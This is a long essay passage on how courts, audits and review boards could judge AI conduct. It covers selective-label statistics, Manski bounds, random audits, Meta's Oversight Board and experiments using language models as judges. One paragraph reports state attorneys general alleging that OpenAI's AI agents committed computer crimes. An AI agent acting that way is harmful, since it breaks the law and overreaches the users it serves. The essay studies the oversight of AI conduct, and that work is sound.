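Even a plaintiff with a serious injury may be unable to prove what an AI system did. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examine disputes about AI and other automated systems and identify seven things that a system's developer or user often has and the other side lacks: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

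Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22". To get access to the model or its logs, a plaintiff has to explain why they are necessary, which she may be unable to do without them. Companies can also object that the material is a trade secret, or that releasing it would invade other users' privacy. The privacy objection has some force in the *New York Times* case, because the disputed logs include conversations of people who have nothing to do with the newspaper.

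Criminal courts use a program called TrueAllele to interpret DNA samples. In 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access to its source code, courts refused to order disclosure. In one refusal, a California court relied on expert testimony and published studies that came largely from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it.

A New Jersey court granted access in *State v. Pickett*, partly because the defendant could point to problems with a similar DNA program called FST. An audit of FST's code had revealed a design choice that could exaggerate the likelihood of guilt and was not apparent from the program's documentation. The audit was possible only because another court had ordered disclosure of the code. DNA software differs considerably from a chatbot. Cen and colleagues also studied cases where access was in dispute, so their figures can't show how often plaintiffs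 get what they need without a dispute.

They also found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the case often settled. This is a more specific version of the prediction that better-informed defendants will settle the cases they deserve to lose. The strongest evidence of a fault can emerge during a lawsuit and lead to a settlement, so no judge writes an opinion about it.

A user's conversations with a chatbot may survive, which helps families who sue. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. But one user's conversations can't show how the system responded to other teenagers or what the company's tests found before release. A court would want to know both before deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

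Cen and colleagues propose that judges consider substitutes when a company won't hand over a model. For example, user logs, permission to send the model test questions, and enough computing power to run those tests might together reveal as much as access to its internal workings. This only helps if the model still exists, but a developer may have updated or withdrawn it by the time the case begins.

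### Cases that governments choose

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to hire a lawyer. On 14 October 2026, eight of them announced suits against OpenAI, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages.

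The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicides and violence, as private plaintiffs do, but also poor tax advice, harm to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. They also allege that the company's AI agents committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Some of the alleged harms are small or scattered ones that individuals rarely take to court.

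Governments are also less likely to stop pursuing a company when the families settle. Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement notice, alleging "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices" (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but governments can usually continue to enforce their laws. In October, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of Character.AI would have to address safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

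The governments' cases are still not a representative sample. Most state attorneys general are elected, and harm to children attracts more public attention than bad tax advice. Attorneys general also settle cases, as they did with Meta in August 2026. The OpenAI suits are mainly about what the company told consumers, so a court could decide them by comparing OpenAI's advertising with its safety record, without saying how a reasonable chatbot should respond.

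If all nine similar suits reach a decision, each court will have considered much the same conduct under broadly similar consumer laws. Disagreement among the courts would give some idea of how much the result depends on the judge, which can't be learned from a single case.

### Are the courts too slow?

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay changes how courts decide cases, as well as when. While the *New York Times* case was pending, AI companies and their customers invested heavily on the assumption that training on copyrighted text was lawful. In the early months of 2026, the docket grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. A judge who might have ruled against AI companies in 2023 would now have to consider the economic damage of doing so.

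He says this although he tends to hope courts will find training to be fair use. Delay can also discourage the use of AI. Hospitals that don't know whether they would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may not use it, even where it would help patients. Wilf-Townsend would like lawmakers to rely more on regulators, independent auditors and clear rules about what protects a company from liability. He also thinks judges could move faster.

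His account of the delays is convincing. The claim that they have already biased the outcomes of the copyright cases is harder to test, because nobody can know how the same judges would have ruled in 2023.

The R Street author goes further and describes regulation by lawsuit as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". This is close to the objection that decided cases are rare and unrepresentative, although R Street's main concern is that litigation will hold back innovation. The author argues that many people with real injuries will never get to court and that companies will pay to settle frivolous claims. Both could be true, but the author doesn't estimate how common either is. In the malpractice files, weak claims sometimes led to a payment, but much less often than strong ones.

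R Street would prefer that industry groups develop standards and courts enforce them. That would give courts something more definite to apply and also let AI companies write much of the standard they are judged by.

Jamison and Chelle, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, view the courts more favourably. They argue that judges are defining responsible use of AI case by case, mostly by extending existing law to the people and companies behind the technology, and that this lets the law adapt as AI changes without writing early guesses into statute. They acknowledge that lawsuits are slow and expensive, that the parties bear the burden of developing the law, and that a few courts in California and New York have an outsized influence.

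Jamison and Chelle's examples suggest that courts have defined much less than they claim. Of the five cases they name, *Garcia* and *iTutorGroup* ended in settlements, and two copyright cases were still open when they wrote. *Walters v. OpenAI* is the only one in which a court decided whether the defendant was liable. A Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because of OpenAI's disclaimers and the lack of "actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard for whether it is. Jamison and Chelle also conclude from *iTutorGroup* that employers remain responsible for their hiring software, which is probably right, but the settlement didn't establish it.

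### One ruling for every copy

A better argument for the courts than these examples is that a ruling on a chatbot's design can cover every copy. If a court found that releasing Character.AI without age checks was negligent, the finding would be relevant to every child who had used it, and the company could fix the problem for all of them with one update.

*Garcia* gives this argument some legal support, because Conway was willing to treat the design of the app as a product. Also, if a company fully contests an issue and loses, American judges can sometimes stop it from contesting that issue again against another plaintiff. A company's win doesn't stop the next plaintiff from raising the same issue, because she hasn't yet had a chance to argue her case.

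The more claims a ruling would affect, the more a company will pay to avoid it. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $2 million at trial, and a win would bring the same award to 100 other families who would otherwise get nothing. Ignoring legal costs, the trial is worth an average of $1 million to the family. It costs the company an average of $101 million, half of the $202 million it would owe if it lost. Almost any settlement between $1 million and $101 million would suit both sides. The company might offer less if it expected news of the settlement to attract the other families, but it would still have a strong reason to avoid a trial.

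A ruling on design also leaves out conduct that depends on the circumstances, such as the cleaning agent's decision to leave one puddle for four minutes. If the court misjudges the design, its mistake also applies to every copy.

The other difficulty is that developers replace their models. If a company releases a new version every six months and a court rules four years after someone was hurt, the company will have released about eight newer versions. It can argue that the ruling has little to do with its current model.

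How long a ruling on an AI system stays useful depends on what the court ruled on. Age checks, testing before release and complaint procedures can stay the same from one version to the next, so a ruling about them might remain useful for years, but a ruling on how one version answered a distressed teenager might concern a system that nobody can use or test any more.

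## What judged actions can tell us about unjudged ones

Courts have ruled on very little AI conduct so far, so developers, insurers and regulators may have to draw conclusions from whatever cases exist, most of them about people. To a statistician, this is a data set in which only the conduct courts have judged has a label, such as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Whether those labels support any conclusions about the rest depends on how the decided cases came to court.

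### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Computer scientists have studied a similar gap in bail decisions. Researchers can see whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another offence before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Data like these have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which cases have a correct answer on record. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced it in a 2018 study of whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges.

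Released defendants may be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with the same charges and criminal records would have behaved. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, explains that judges also respond to things the data leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court. Two defendants who look identical in the data may therefore differ in ways that led a judge to jail one and release the other.

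The bail researchers avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 offend again, and a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 150 offend again. Researchers can use an algorithm to choose 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 50 of those 100 offended, the remaining 800 include 130 offenders, 20 fewer than among the 800 the strict judge released. The researchers can check how all 900 behaved because the lenient judge released them. With this method, they showed that algorithms could outperform some judges.

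Some defendants stay in jail whichever judge they get. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much the unrecorded factors mattered. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so hardly any labels are missing. They estimated how many defendants would offend under such a judge by extending the trend among real judges in New York City. For example, if 12% of defendants offend under judges who release 60%, and 16% offend under judges who release 80%, a straight line reaches 20% at a release rate of 100%.

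The average release rate in New York was 73%, so the line did not have to extend far. Arnold and colleagues used the method to test an algorithm they trained without information on race. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to offend or miss court.

### Looking for a similar method for lawsuits

For lawsuits, a court that ruled on every dispute would be the equivalent of a supremely lenient judge. The medieval English judges who sent settled cases to juries came fairly close. Modern judges differ in how many of their cases end in a ruling. Where courts assign cases at random, a researcher could try to extend that trend to a hypothetical judge whose cases all end in one.

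The trend would have to extend much further than in the bail studies. Suppose plaintiffs win 45% of rulings under judges who decide 2% of their cases, and 47% under judges who decide 6%. A straight line implies that plaintiffs would win 94% if judges decided every case. If the second figure were 46%, the line would give about 70%. In the bail example, a one-point error in the second figure changes the answer only from 20% to 18%.

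The labels also differ in kind, because whether a defendant missed a court date doesn't depend on what the judge thought, while a finding of negligence is itself a court's opinion. The doctors who reviewed malpractice files often disagreed with the verdicts.

Comparing judges also leaves out conduct that never led to a lawsuit. To learn about that conduct, a researcher would need something, perhaps access to lawyers, that changes people's chances of suing without changing how defendants behave. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* reports that five or six rural counties in Georgia have no resident lawyer. Shop managers in those counties might take less care because nobody sues them, which would spoil the comparison. An AI cleaning agent that runs the same software everywhere would behave more uniformly, so this method may suit AI better than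 it suits people. But even in the counties with the most lawyers, very few puddles would lead to a court judgment.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. If one broken wrist in ten leads to a ruling but only one bruise in a thousand does, each ruling about a wrist can stand for ten injuries and each ruling about a bruise for a thousand. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this works only if every kind of case has some real chance of getting a label. In New Hampshire, for example, people accused of murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no data on what they would do if released. Similarly, a puddle that nobody slips on has almost no chance of a ruling, so there may be no rulings about such puddles to weight.

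Another idea from this research is to fill in some missing labels by consensus. If different decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researcher assumes the outcome would have been bad. For lawsuits, this might mean assuming a claim has no merit if every lawyer turns it down. But Alexander's earlier research with two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims to wage and hour disputes, which were easier to prove, and that even people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer.

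*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to work out a range of possible answers when the data can't support a single one.

### The widest possible range

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades developing methods for finding such ranges. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, begins with the case where researchers know nothing about why some outcomes are missing. Suppose courts judge 1% of actions and find 60% of those unreasonable. Let q be the unknown share of the other 99% that are unreasonable. The overall share is then

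0.60 × 0.01 + q × 0.99.

The court data are consistent with any overall share from 0.6% to 99.6%. The share is 0.6% if every unjudged action was reasonable (q = 0) and 99.6% if every one was unreasonable (q = 1).

This range is as wide with a million rulings as with a thousand if the rulings still cover only 1% of actions. Manski contrasts this with ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For most standards, courts judge far less than 1% of the conduct, so the range is even wider.

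Only assumptions about the unjudged actions, or labels for some of them, can narrow the range. The table shows what several assumptions would achieve.

| Assumption about the unjudged 99% | Overall share that is unreasonable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 99.6% |
| Unreasonable at least as often as judged actions | 60% to 99.6% |
| Unreasonable no more often than judged actions | 0.6% to 60% |
| Unreasonable at most a tenth as often as judged actions | 0.6% to 6.5% |
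| At least 99 in 100 are plainly acceptable | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Unreasonable exactly as often as judged actions | 60% |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The last row gives a single number by assuming that labels are "missing at random", meaning that whether a court judged an action had nothing to do with whether the action was reasonable. Researchers often make this assumption, but Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be very hard to defend for lawsuits.

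The assumption that unjudged actions are no worse than judged ones is easier to accept. It seems reasonable for conduct as a whole, since negligence in the New York hospital study was far more common among claims than among patients in general. But it seems unsafe for disputes that settled, because settled claims in the insurers' files involved errors more often than tried ones.

Of the assumptions that leave a range instead of a single estimate, the assumption that nearly all unjudged actions are plainly acceptable narrows the range most. It may well be true for the cleaning agent, because most of its 720,000 daily decisions concern dry floors, where there is no reason to send a mop. But the range narrows only because the estimate includes so many trivial decisions. If the judged 1% all concerned wet floors, and so did one in 100 of the unjudged decisions, the share of wet-floor decisions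 that were unreasonable could still be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

### An example from the pandemic

In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this method to a problem much like that of rare court cases. By 6 April 2020, health services had tested only about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy, mostly those who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. Without assumptions about the people not tested, researchers could infer almost nothing from the tests about how many people had caught the virus.

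Manski and Molinari then assumed that people who had been tested were at least as likely to have had the virus as people who hadn't. This reduced the range of possible infection rates to between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. These ranges are still very wide, but Manski and Molinari used them to calculate that the death rate among everyone infected in Italy could be at most 8.6%, compared with 12.5% among people with a confirmed infection.

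They also allowed for mistakes in the tests, treating positive results as reliable but assuming that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had caught the virus. Courts make mistakes too. If a third of the defendants whom courts clear actually behaved unreasonably, the share of judged actions that are unreasonable rises from 60% to about 73%. If we assume only that unjudged actions are no worse than judged ones, the upper limit for all conduct also rises to 73%, so a court's mistakes about a few cases can affect what we conclude about the rest.

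A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Manski recommends working out the most each option could lose compared with the best choice, then picking the option for which that figure is smallest. Suppose each unreasonable decision by the cleaning agent costs shoppers ten cents on average, and a software change would prevent all such decisions. If between 0.6% and 6.5% of decisions are unreasonable, the change would save between about $430 and $4,700 a day. By Manski's criterion, the change is worth making if it costs less than the midpoint, about $2,600 a day.

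With the full range of 0.6% to 99.6%, the criterion would favour the change even at $36,000 a day, so ignorance alone would justify spending nearly fourteen times as much. The criterion makes sense only if someone first rules out the possibilities that nobody believes.

### Finding the decision threshold

Missing labels can matter much less to someone who wants to know where the legal threshold lies. Suppose courts have excused shops for puddles left for 5, 12 and 18 minutes, and held them liable for puddles left for 25, 40 and 120 minutes. If the courts are consistent and time is all that matters, the threshold lies between 18 and 25 minutes, regardless of how many other puddles there were or how long they were left.

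Selection can even make the threshold easier to find. Suppose puddles last anywhere up to an hour and the threshold is 20 minutes. Ten rulings on randomly chosen puddles would narrow the threshold to a range averaging about 11 minutes. If only puddles within ten minutes of the threshold reached court, ten rulings would narrow it to a range averaging less than 4 minutes. In Priest and Klein's model, close cases are the most likely to go to trial, so selection would help locate the threshold even though it ruins an estimate of how often shops are careless.

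A court that could choose its cases would do even better. It could narrow a gap of an hour to less than a minute with six rulings by always choosing a puddle from the middle of the remaining gap. But courts have to take the cases people bring, and if shops settle every case they expect to lose, no ruling will set an upper limit.

Anyone who knows the threshold from court cases can look for unreasonable conduct that no court has judged. The supermarket chain could use its camera footage to count how often a puddle lay on the floor for more than 25 minutes. This method suits AI systems well because they often keep detailed logs, but it works only if the logs record whatever the threshold depends on.

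Waldfogel's 1995 study, *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, also estimated the threshold, or decision standard, but used the results of cases without looking at their facts. He compared how many cases went to trial under different judges and how many of those plaintiffs won. He used these differences to estimate the standard, how unequal the stakes were and how uncertain the parties were. His estimates depend on Priest and Klein's model, and they describe only the cases that people filed, so they can't show how much of all conduct falls below the standard.

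### When care has many dimensions

Reasonable care rarely depends on one factor. A judge may also consider the size of the puddle, how busy the shop was, and how many staff were free. If only time mattered, a new case could always be compared with an earlier one by how long the puddle had been there. But when several factors matter, the new case may be worse in some ways and better in others, so the earlier ruling doesn't determine the outcome.

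This problem grows quickly. Suppose there are k factors that vary independently. The chance that one of two cases is worse than the other on every factor is

1/2^(k − 1).

The chance is 100% with one factor, 50% with two, about 3% with six and 0.2% with ten. Other precedents can still help, but only if the judge decides how much weight each factor deserves.

A theory of reasonable care can reduce the number of dimensions. In Hylton's model, for example, the size of the puddle and the number of shoppers matter only through their effect on the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent. A few close cases might be enough to show how courts compare the two. But the conclusions depend on whether courts follow the theory, which is the trade-off Manski describes.

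Judges are also likely to disagree most about close cases, where malpractice payments matched merit least well. Suppose each judge has a personal threshold for how long a puddle may be left, and these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Ten rulings by different judges on puddles left for about 20 minutes would estimate the average with a typical error of about 4 minutes. A hundred rulings would reduce the error to about 1.3 minutes. If all judges used the same threshold, a hundred rulings on puddles left for times within ten minutes of it would narrow the range in which it could lie to about 24 seconds.

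Close cases are still the most useful here, since nearly all judges agree about the clear ones. But we learn less from each close case than we would if judges were consistent, and very little from a single one.

Precedent can make judges more consistent. If later judges follow the first ruling on a 20-minute puddle, the threshold becomes easier to predict. But if that first ruling could have gone either way, it was more a choice of threshold than evidence of an existing one. Courts in different states may also create different thresholds, as they did in the 461 decisions on construction losses, and each jurisdiction has only a fraction of the cases. Kolt and colleagues note that an AI system would have to work out which jurisdiction's law applies to each action, which may depend on where its servers, its user or the people it affects are located.

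### From human cases to AI conduct

Even a clear threshold for people may not apply to an AI system. Shop employees may get 20 minutes to find a puddle because they have other work to do. Giving an AI cleaning agent the same 20 minutes would be what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation", which means extending a conclusion to new situations by relying on assumptions that don't hold up.

Some rulings about people also apply to AI systems, at least in one direction. If 25 minutes was too long for a busy employee, it is presumably too long for an agent that saw the puddle at once and had a cleaner free. But a ruling that excused an employee after 18 minutes doesn't excuse the agent, so the human cases would set an upper limit of 25 minutes for the agent and leave shorter delays undecided. Where an AI system is less capable than a person, the reverse applies. A chatbot can't examine a patient,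 so advice that would be careless from a doctor at the bedside might be the best the chatbot could do, although it could still tell the patient to see a doctor.

Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply if they were human. Recent laws in California and New York similarly refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This comparison helps with theft, because emptying someone's bank account is much the same act whoever does it. It helps less with reasonable care, because no court has judged a person who could watch 1,000 shops at once.

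Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that some legal concepts, such as intent, may not suit AI systems. A court deciding whether a salesman committed fraud may ask whether he knew his statement to the customer was false. It isn't obvious what the equivalent question would be for a chatbot that makes the same statement, so even a large collection of fraud cases might not settle how to judge the chatbot.

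### Software that predicts lawsuits

Lawyers already use software that learns from past cases. Alexander's chapter examines tools that predict how a motion, claim or lawsuit will end. These tools look for patterns in court records, using information such as the facts, the legal claims, the judge and the lawyers. In theory, they could make legal advice cheaper and help people with little money decide whether to sue.

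Published results for predicting court decisions vary widely. In one study of motions in state courts, software predicted the result correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. A study of the French Supreme Court reported a score of 98%. Alexander warns that some of the best results may come from a flaw in the research. The software reads the court's own account of the facts and the law, which judges or their clerks often write when they already know how the case will end. An AI agent deciding what to do has no such account to read.

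The data are also less complete than they look. Counts of the summary judgment opinions one Texas judge had written in patent cases ranged from nine to 32 across legal research products. Alexander also mentions the lack of reliable data on settlements. And a tool may predict that a certain lawyer will win because she usually does, when she usually wins because she turns down weak cases. Hiring her would then help a weak claim less than the prediction suggests.

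Alexander worries most about what could happen if the prediction tools worked well. In 2005, the California Supreme Court ordered a woman to pay child support for twins whom her former partner had conceived by artificial insemination while they were together. The law referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided a similar case. Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have given the claim much chance. If lawyers turn down claims with low scores, courts see fewer new arguments and the law stops adapting. She calls this "a sort of super stare decisis", after the Latin name for following precedent.

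A tool that predicts whether legal claims will succeed could preserve its own mistakes. Suppose it gives one type of discrimination claim a 30% chance of success, and lawyers refuse anything below 50%. If courts become more sympathetic and would now uphold 60% of these claims, no new rulings will show the change, because nobody brings the claims. The tool has the same problem as a bail judge who jails every defendant of a certain type and never learns how they would have behaved if released.

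Alexander wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and part of her argument relies on software being weak at reasoning by analogy. Current models are far better at this. But her argument about lawyers' choices doesn't depend on that weakness, since an accurate forecast of defeat can also discourage a lawyer from trying to change the law. She also raises the more hopeful possibility that lawyers will use safe cases to fund risky ones or discover types of claim that others have neglected. She regards the overall effect as an open empirical question.

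She suggests safeguards such as giving the software extra training on unusual claims that succeeded and having government lawyers bring cases that private lawyers avoid. The extra training would make the software less conservative, but it would still use only cases that somebody took to court.

### Models trained on decided cases

Nay proposed training AI systems on records of what people did and how courts valued it. Kolt and colleagues describe newer work, including a 2025 paper by Chen and Zhang, on building collections of past decisions to guide what AI systems do. Whoever builds such a collection can choose which situations to include, so it could cover ordinary conduct that never leads to a lawsuit, which a collection drawn from court opinions can't.

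Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of its training. If those examples also come from court opinions, a good score shows only that the model can handle litigated conduct. If a model agrees with courts on 95% of judged actions, and courts judge 1% of all actions, Manski's method can only place its accuracy over all actions between about 1% and almost 100%. The bottom of that range is implausible for a capable model, but for reasons other than the test score.

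D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for testing a new system come from the human decisions the system is supposed to improve. The paper comments on new statistical methods for this problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues tried out in a criminal justice setting. Such methods work best where there are records of many similar decisions, as there are for bail hearings.

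A model's warnings can be much less reliable outside court than inside it, even if the model classifies each kind of conduct equally well in both settings, because unreasonable conduct can be much more common in court cases. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of reasonable conduct and 90% of unreasonable conduct. If 600 of 1,000 court cases involve unreasonable conduct, it flags 540 of those and 40 of the other 400, so 93% of its warnings are correct. If only ten of 1,000 ordinary actions are unreasonable, it flags nine of those and 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of its warnings are correct.

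If the model blocked every action it flagged, it would stop about one reasonable action in ten. A developer could reduce these false alarms by adjusting the model for how rare unreasonable conduct is in ordinary use, but that requires an estimate that court cases can't provide.

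## Random audits, review boards and AI judges

One way to estimate how often an AI system misbehaves is to judge a random sample of its actions, as tax authorities have long done with tax returns.

### Audits of random taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks most returns for audit because something about them looks wrong, so these audits are a poor guide to taxpayers in general, just as malpractice claims are a poor guide to doctors in general. The IRS therefore also audits randomly chosen taxpayers through its National Research Program. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS, the results help the agency estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay, and update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

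Suppose ordinary audits, which target returns that look suspicious, find errors in 70% of returns, and random audits find errors in 10%. Only the 10% is an estimate for all taxpayers. The formula that selects suspicious returns works, since the returns it picks are seven times as likely to contain errors as returns picked at random. If the random audits also find a kind of error that the formula never flags, the IRS can add it to the formula. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007) reports that random audits reduce the share of ordinary audits that end with no change to the return, so fewer honest people go through an ordinary audit.

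The New York hospital study was in effect a random audit of medicine, so it could show how much negligence never led to a claim.

Random selection doesn't help with violations that the auditors can't see. An earlier IRS programme examined about 50,000 individual returns at a time. According to Erard's *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, its estimates still needed a substantial correction for violations the auditors had missed. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a report from the US Congress's audit agency, found that the IRS had not examined the root causes of undetected violations. An audit of the supermarket's cleaning agent would have the same weakness if glare on a camera hid a puddle from both the agent and its log.

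Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and US law doesn't compensate them for it. Random audits of a chatbot would intrude on users' privacy, because a random sample of conversations will include some very personal ones.

### What a clean sample can hide

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen AI actions and find no breach of the standard. The true breach rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance that n random actions include no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

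p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find no breaches, they can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain no breaches less than 5% of the time. But a 0.3% rate would still mean 3 million breaches in a billion actions. The table shows how many actions reviewers would have to check to establish a lower limit, assuming five minutes per action and a 2,000-hour working year.

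| Random actions checked, with no breach found | Upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches still possible in a billion actions | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 83 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 | 420 years |

A limit of 0.3% may be good enough if a typical breach is a puddle left on the floor a few minutes too long, but not if it is a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. Suppose that happens in one conversation in a million, or 1,000 times in a billion conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one case.

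If one affected family in twenty complained, there would be 50 complaints. The selection effect is useful here because the people who were harmed report their own cases. Their complaints can't show how many other cases there were, but they would reveal a problem that the random sample would almost certainly miss. Lawsuits and complaints are therefore better for discovering rare, severe harms, while random audits are better for measuring common ones.

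When breaches are rare, reviewers' false findings can easily outnumber the real ones, just as a model's false warnings about ordinary conduct can. The doctors who read the New York hospital records had to apply a standard rather than the detailed rules that tax auditors have, and they often disagreed.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta uses software for much of the work of checking whether huge numbers of posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads break its rules. Its Oversight Board, a panel that includes academics and former politicians, is probably the closest existing parallel to a court for AI conduct. The Board's decisions about individual posts are binding on Meta.

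Most cases submitted to the Oversight Board come from users who have already been through Meta's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases that it considers "significant and difficult", as Facebook's *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* (2020) explains. The Board then chooses which ones to hear. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals that year, eight of them referred by Meta, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

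The appeals are a skewed sample of Meta's decisions. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, and only 7% from Central and South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live.

Of the 65 decisions, 31 were "summary" decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that these are cases in which Meta reversed its decision after the Board had selected the post for review. Unlike a company that settles a lawsuit, Meta can't avoid a ruling this way, because the Board still publishes an analysis of the original decision. But the reversals also suggest that Meta reviews a post more carefully once the Board has selected it, and nearly all other posts never get that closer review.

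The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in a 2022 article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, that reviewing cases one by one can't govern decisions made on this scale. She thinks the more important choices come before any individual case, when a company designs its rules and software and decides which kinds of error it prefers. In her view, people try to improve content moderation by adding appeals because they wrongly picture it as a series of court-like rulings on speech. She wants regulators to examine the whole system rather than individual cases. Simple arithmetic supports her. If software wrongly removed 1% of 100 million posts, it would make a million mistakes, and a board that reversed 65 of them would leave 999,935.

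The Board's defenders can reply that a single decision can affect far more posts than the one in dispute, because the Board also makes recommendations. These aren't binding, but Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days. After the Board decided a case about an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling content that AI had created or changed. In 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone.

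However, some of the Board's largest effects came from policy advisory opinions, in which it examines a rule instead of a post. One concerned Meta's practice of removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", for people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals than any other, and Meta then relaxed the ban. Another opinion led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people began the exercise within three months. These examples partly support Douek, since the Board brought about the changes by acting less like a court.

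The overall effect of the recommendations is also hard to judge. The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already followed 74% of the 317 recommendations the Board has made since 2021. By August 2025, published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 60 and partially implemented 47. In Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta calls the Board "a model for governing content at scale", but Meta also funds it. Readers can't tell from the decisions or the recommendations how often Meta gets an ordinary post wrong.

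The Board is still taking cases and has funding through 2027. In June 2026 it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, according to Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026). On 2 December it announced another case on the subject, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

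Other review bodies handle many more disputes. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 from users in the European Union in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and over half were eligible. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken, so this figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions.

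### Experiments with AI judges

An AI model could judge every action in a log, which would remove the need for a sample. At the one cent per verdict assumed earlier, a billion verdicts would cost $10 million. Several researchers have tested whether models can make such legal judgments.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o. It mostly followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the human judges did the reverse. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the judges. The number of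 judges was small, though, and GPT-4o had to work from its own summaries of the longest documents.

A second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared a rule with a standard. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps the amount at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming follows a rule and uses the law of the state where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota follows a standard and uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the original experiment, took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

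GPT-5 gave the answer counted as correct in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some older models did no better than the judges.

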